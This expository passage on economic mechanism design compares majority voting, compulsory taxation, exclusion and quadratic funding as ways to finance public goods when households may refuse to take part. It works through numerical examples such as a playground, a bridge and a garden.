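The impossibility results for private values assume that one household can leave everyone without a project by refusing to take part. Many groups don't work that way. A council may go ahead after a vote, a tax office may collect the money anyway, a pool may lock out people without a ticket, and a sponsor may pay what residents won't. Each of these makes projects easier to fund but usually leaves someone worse off.

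### Refusing a plan but not the vote

Grüner and Koriyama (2012), in *Public goods, participation constraints, and democracy*, take a majority vote as the outside option. If anyone rejects a proposed mechanism, the group votes on the project and, if it passes, splits the cost equally.

Three households are considering a playground that costs 180. Each values it at 160 or 40, with equal chances and independently of the others. The playground is worth building unless all three value it at 40, since the total value is 240 even if only one household values it at 160.

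In a vote, households that value the playground at 160 say yes, because each would pay a share of 60, and those that value it at 40 say no. The playground is therefore built only if at least two households value it at 160. A household that values it at 40 has a one-in-four chance of being outvoted by the other two, in which case it loses 20, so its expected loss is 5.

Now suppose someone proposes a mechanism that builds the playground whenever it is worth its cost. A household that reports 40 pays 45, and those that report 160 split the rest, so one such household pays 90, two pay 67.5 each, and three pay 60 each.

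| | Majority vote | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| How often they build | 50% | 87.5% |
| Expected gain at a value of 160 | 75 | 88.75 |
| Expected gain at a value of 40 | −5 | −3.75 |

Both kinds of household prefer the mechanism. A household with a value of 40 pays for the playground more often, but it loses only 5 each time instead of 20. Reporting honestly is also better on average, because a household with a value of 160 would expect only 86.25 if it claimed 40.

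If a refusal meant no playground, no efficient mechanism with a balanced budget would satisfy everyone. As with the streetlight, a household with a value of 160 must expect to gain at least 90 more than one with a value of 40, or it would claim 40 too. The average gain is 42.5 per household, so a household with a value of 40 can expect at most 42.5 − 45 = −2.5. That is worse for it than having no playground, but better than the vote.

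Grüner and Koriyama stress that the result does not hold for every distribution of values. If the high value were 120 instead of 160, one high-value household would still make the playground worth building, but the same calculation gives a low-value household at most −7.5. That household would prefer the vote, which blocks the project more often.

Grüner and Koriyama find that, in large groups, the approach works for some distributions of values and fails for others. Suppose a park costs 1 per household, and 40% of the households in a large town value it at 5 and the rest at 0. The park is worth building, but it would almost always lose the vote. The households that value it at 0 therefore have nearly the same outside option as before, and they refuse.

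A lottery can serve as the outside option for a much wider range of cases. *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) proves that everyone will take part if refusal leads to a random outcome with the same probabilities as the mechanism's own. For the playground, refusal would mean an 87.5% chance that it is built at 60 per household, whatever anyone wants. A household with a value of 40 would expect to lose 17.5. It could get the same result inside the mechanism by flipping a coin to decide which value to report, and reporting honestly is at least as good.

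The objection to this whole approach is that it gets people to participate by threatening them with something worse. The household with a low value accepts a loss of 3.75 only because it would lose 5 under the vote and 17.5 under the lottery. Someone who denies that neighbors may charge her for a playground she doesn't want will already object to the vote.

Replacing the veto with a vote also gives power to whoever writes the proposal. Rong (2018), in *Public Good Provision with Constitutional Constraint*, shows that when voters must approve a mechanism under any voting rule except unanimity, its designer can propose one that provides the public good efficiently. But in *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024), a politician who controls the agenda and needs only some of the votes may do best to pick just enough supporters at random and tax everyone else as heavily as possible. With three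 households, two could vote to make the third pay for the whole playground.

### Taxing people who may not want the project

A tax goes further than a vote because the state can collect it even from people who would reject any plan. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, asks when people would agree to such a tax before they know what they will want. By agreeing, they would accept some losses, as someone might agree to help pay for every bridge in the region although she will rarely cross some of them.

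The answer depends on who keeps the gain. In Bierbrauer's model, a provider organizes the project for profit and returns a fraction $\tau$ of that profit to the people. Compulsory finance has to meet only the ex ante participation constraint, while voluntary finance has to meet the interim one. With $n$ people, each expects to gain

$$V_{\text{compulsory}} = \tau\,\frac{S^*}{n}, \qquad V_{\text{voluntary}} = \tau\,\frac{S^{**}}{n} + (1-\tau)\,R.$$

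$S^*$ is the largest possible expected gain from the project, and $S^{**}$ is the smaller gain when people can refuse. $R$ is the information rent, the gain a provider has to leave each person because it doesn't know her value.

Under compulsion, the provider chooses the efficient project because it can take the whole gain and so wants to maximize it. People get only what the provider returns to them. Under voluntary finance, the provider supplies less than the efficient amount to raise more money, but it cannot take people's information rent.

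For Dora and Emil's streetlight, which costs 1,000 euros, the efficient rule produces an average gain of 167 euros. If the neighbors can refuse, the average gain under the provider's most profitable rule is only 83 euros, half of which goes to the provider and half to the neighbors. The table shows what each neighbor expects, in euros.

| Share of profit returned | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
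| None | 0 | 21 |
| A third | 28 | 28 |
| Half | 42 | 31 |
| All | 83 | 42 |

Agents should accept compulsion if the provider returns more than a third of its profit. Bierbrauer proves that such a threshold, between 0 and 1, exists in general.

People who could choose the provider's motives would choose a benevolent provider and drop the right to refuse, but a regulator may not have that choice. Bierbrauer considers a regulator who sells a firm the right to build the project and collect payments. The regulator doesn't know how much people want the project, and the firm knows its own costs better than the regulator does. The firm may then keep the entire gain, even after paying for the right, so it should not be allowed to charge people more than the project is worth to them.

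The comparison favors compulsion because it assumes that even the greediest provider leaves people no worse off on average than they would be with no project. A real ruler may take more. Grüner cites a remark by Tilman Börgers that a seller who faced no participation constraint could keep the good and still demand unlimited payments.

It also assumes that everyone starts with the same prospects. Someone who knows that she never drives cannot expect gains from one bridge to offset her losses on another. She might reasonably reject a tax that a person who knew nothing about herself would expect to benefit from.

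### Putting up a gate

If a project can keep out people who don't pay, those who refuse go without it. Exclusion can raise a great deal of money. When the villages' bridge cost 55 and anyone could cross it, no village would pay if it expected the other two to build it. With a gate, Ashby would pay up to 60, Brook up to 50 and Combe up to 10.

The villages still have to find out what each is willing to pay. *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (2020) describes the serial cost sharing mechanism, which serves the largest group whose members are all willing to pay equal shares. For the bridge, it works like this:

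1. Each village's share is a third of 55, or about 18.3. Combe refuses, so it loses access.
2. The share for the other two rises to 27.5. Both accept.
3. Ashby and Brook pay 27.5 each and use the bridge.

No village can gain by lying. A village that understates its value either pays the same share or loses access, and Combe could gain access only by agreeing to pay more than the bridge is worth to it. No village loses by taking part, either. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, a 2023 paper on the same rule under another name, defines individual rationality for such cases as a requirement that no agent pays more than it bid and that excluded agents pay nothing.

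When there is no gate, the comparable rule in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem* (2022) is to build only if everybody agrees to pay an equal share. Under that rule, Combe's refusal would cancel the bridge.

Exclusion can also let large groups build projects that they otherwise almost never could. For the 10,001 households, the park costs 1 each and is worth either 3 or 0 to each. Without a fence, they could build it at most 1.2% of the time. With a fence, the half that want it pay about 2 each, and they can practically always build it. Nobody loses from the fence, because the people outside have no use for the park.

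That case is unusually favorable. If the park were worth 0.5 instead of 0 to the other half, the fence would keep out people who would enjoy it and whose visits would cost nothing. The gain per household would be 0.5, compared with 0.75 if everyone could enter. Excluding Combe is wasteful in the same way, since it loses 10 and saves the other villages nothing.

If Combe were let in for 10, Ashby and Brook could also claim to value the bridge at 10, and there would not be enough money for it. Excluding Combe is wasteful, but it is needed to make people reveal that they are willing to pay more.

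Equal shares can also prevent the project from being built at all. If the bridge cost 105, Combe would drop out when asked for a share of 35, Brook would then drop out at 52.5, and Ashby would drop out at the full 105, although the bridge is worth a total of 120 to the three of them.

*Interdependent Public Projects* (2022) studies a harder problem in which a project's value to one person depends on what others know about it. Under certain conditions on how that information combines, a mechanism that excludes some people can guarantee at least a quarter of the best possible welfare while keeping honesty and participation worthwhile.

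A gate also costs money to build and staff, and many projects can't have one. A dike protects everyone behind it, and a streetlight shines on whoever walks past.

### Asking a sponsor to pay

The remaining option is to let everyone use the project and have someone else cover the shortfall. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose a formula for this, now known as quadratic funding. If person $i$ gives $c_i$ to a project, the project receives

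$$F = \Big(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2.$$

A lone donor's gift of 100 brings the project 100. Ten gifts of 10 also add up to 100, but bring it 1,000. The formula rewards broad support because people with a small stake in a project have the strongest reason to leave it to others. (It also rewards anyone who can pose as ten people, so Buterin and colleagues assume that the organizer can verify identities.)

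Suppose five households share a garden. Spending $F$ on it is worth $12\sqrt{F}$ to each of three keen households and $2\sqrt{F}$ to each of the other two. Under the formula, $\sqrt{F}$ is the sum of the square roots of the gifts. So a keen household that gives $c$ adds $12\sqrt{c}$ to its own benefit, and does best to give 36. The others gain $2\sqrt{c}$ and give 1. The garden gets

$$(6+6+6+1+1)^2 = 400.$$

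This amount is efficient because one more unit would be worth exactly 1 to the five households together. If they simply pooled their gifts, the keen households would stop at a total of 36.

But the gifts add up to only 110, so somebody has to pay the other 290. If a charity pays it, all five households gain. Buterin and colleagues first assume an equal tax on everyone, which would be 58 per household.

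| | Each keen household | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the garden | 240 | 40 |
| Gift | 36 | 1 |
| Tax | 58 | 58 |
| Net gain | 146 | −19 |

The total gain is 400, the highest possible, yet two of the households would be better off with no garden. Each of them would do better to give nothing. If one did, the garden would receive 361, the tax would fall to 50.4, and that household would lose 12.4 instead of 19. It would still bear most of the loss because the other four households' gifts already commit it to the tax.

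Making the keen households pay the whole tax would leave everyone better off, but the organizer can recognize them only by their gifts. If larger gifts meant higher taxes, these households would give less.

Buterin and colleagues nevertheless describe their mechanism as individually rational. They mean that a person who wants to support a project never does better by giving to it outside the system, since every unit given inside adds at least one unit to the project's funding. This compares two ways of giving but leaves out the tax. They acknowledge that an equal tax may be a problem when a project's benefits are very uneven.

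They also find that if people take the tax into account and can pay to reduce a project's funding, spending stops when another unit is worth about 2 to the community instead of 1. The effect is much smaller if people can't pay to reduce funding and most projects benefit only a few people.

A sponsor's money replaces the tax, but the sponsor's budget is limited and the subsidy grows quickly with the number of contributors. If ten people give 1 each, the subsidy is 90, and if a hundred do, it is 9,900. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) finds this pattern in data from Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. When the subsidies under the formula exceed the pool, Gitcoin scales them all down. People who expect this give less than the efficient amount. In one round, a 25% increase in the pool barely changed the shortage.

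Buterin and colleagues' limited-budget version pays each project a mixture of the quadratic amount and the sum of its gifts, so the project still gets at least what people gave it. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) studies a variant that distributes only the sponsor's money and keeps the gifts, perhaps for later rounds. A project can then receive less than its supporters gave, so a lone supporter would do better to give to the project directly.

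### A right or a veto?

Whether these remedies are acceptable depends partly on what one thinks the participation constraint is for. Bierbrauer describes it both as the greatest possible protection of economic freedom, because nobody can interfere with how a person spends her money, and as a veto, because any change from the status quo needs everyone's agreement.

The best case for treating refusal as a right begins with the fact that other people can't see what a project is worth to someone. An official who overrides a person's refusal is guessing at that value, and may benefit from guessing wrong. Grüner builds on Friedrich Hayek, who defined oppression as one person restricting another's reasonable options. Hayek's remedy was a private sphere, a set of decisions that nobody else may interfere with. This can protect people from rulers whose motives nobody can check. It also protects a person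 who loses every time and so isn't helped by a gain on average.

The best argument for calling the participation constraint a veto is that the status quo is not neutral. A firm must buy the consent of residents near a proposed plant if they have a right to clean air, but the residents must pay the firm not to operate if it has a right to do so. The constraint protects whichever side held the right to begin with. Grüner accepts that one person's private sphere can impose costs on others, and so asks how society should allocate such rights instead of taking them as given. Athanasiou and Valletta find that strategyproof mechanisms without coercion require consensus, which means a household that would lose a little from a project can deny its neighbors a much larger benefit.

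The two sides can agree that a person should be able to keep her money and still disagree about whether she should be able to stop the project. If everyone's values were known, these would be separate questions, because a town could excuse the households that have no use for a park and charge the others. When values are private, the town cannot tell the two groups apart. In the town of 10,001 households, the park fails even if nobody vetoes it, because each household has a right not to pay more than it says the park is worth.

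A weaker right might satisfy some people on both sides. Grüner's constraint protects a person even from collective punishment by those who take part. Grüner mentions an alternative in which people may decline to join and act as they please, but the members may act as they please toward them. Combe could then keep its money, and Ashby and Brook could put a gate on the bridge.
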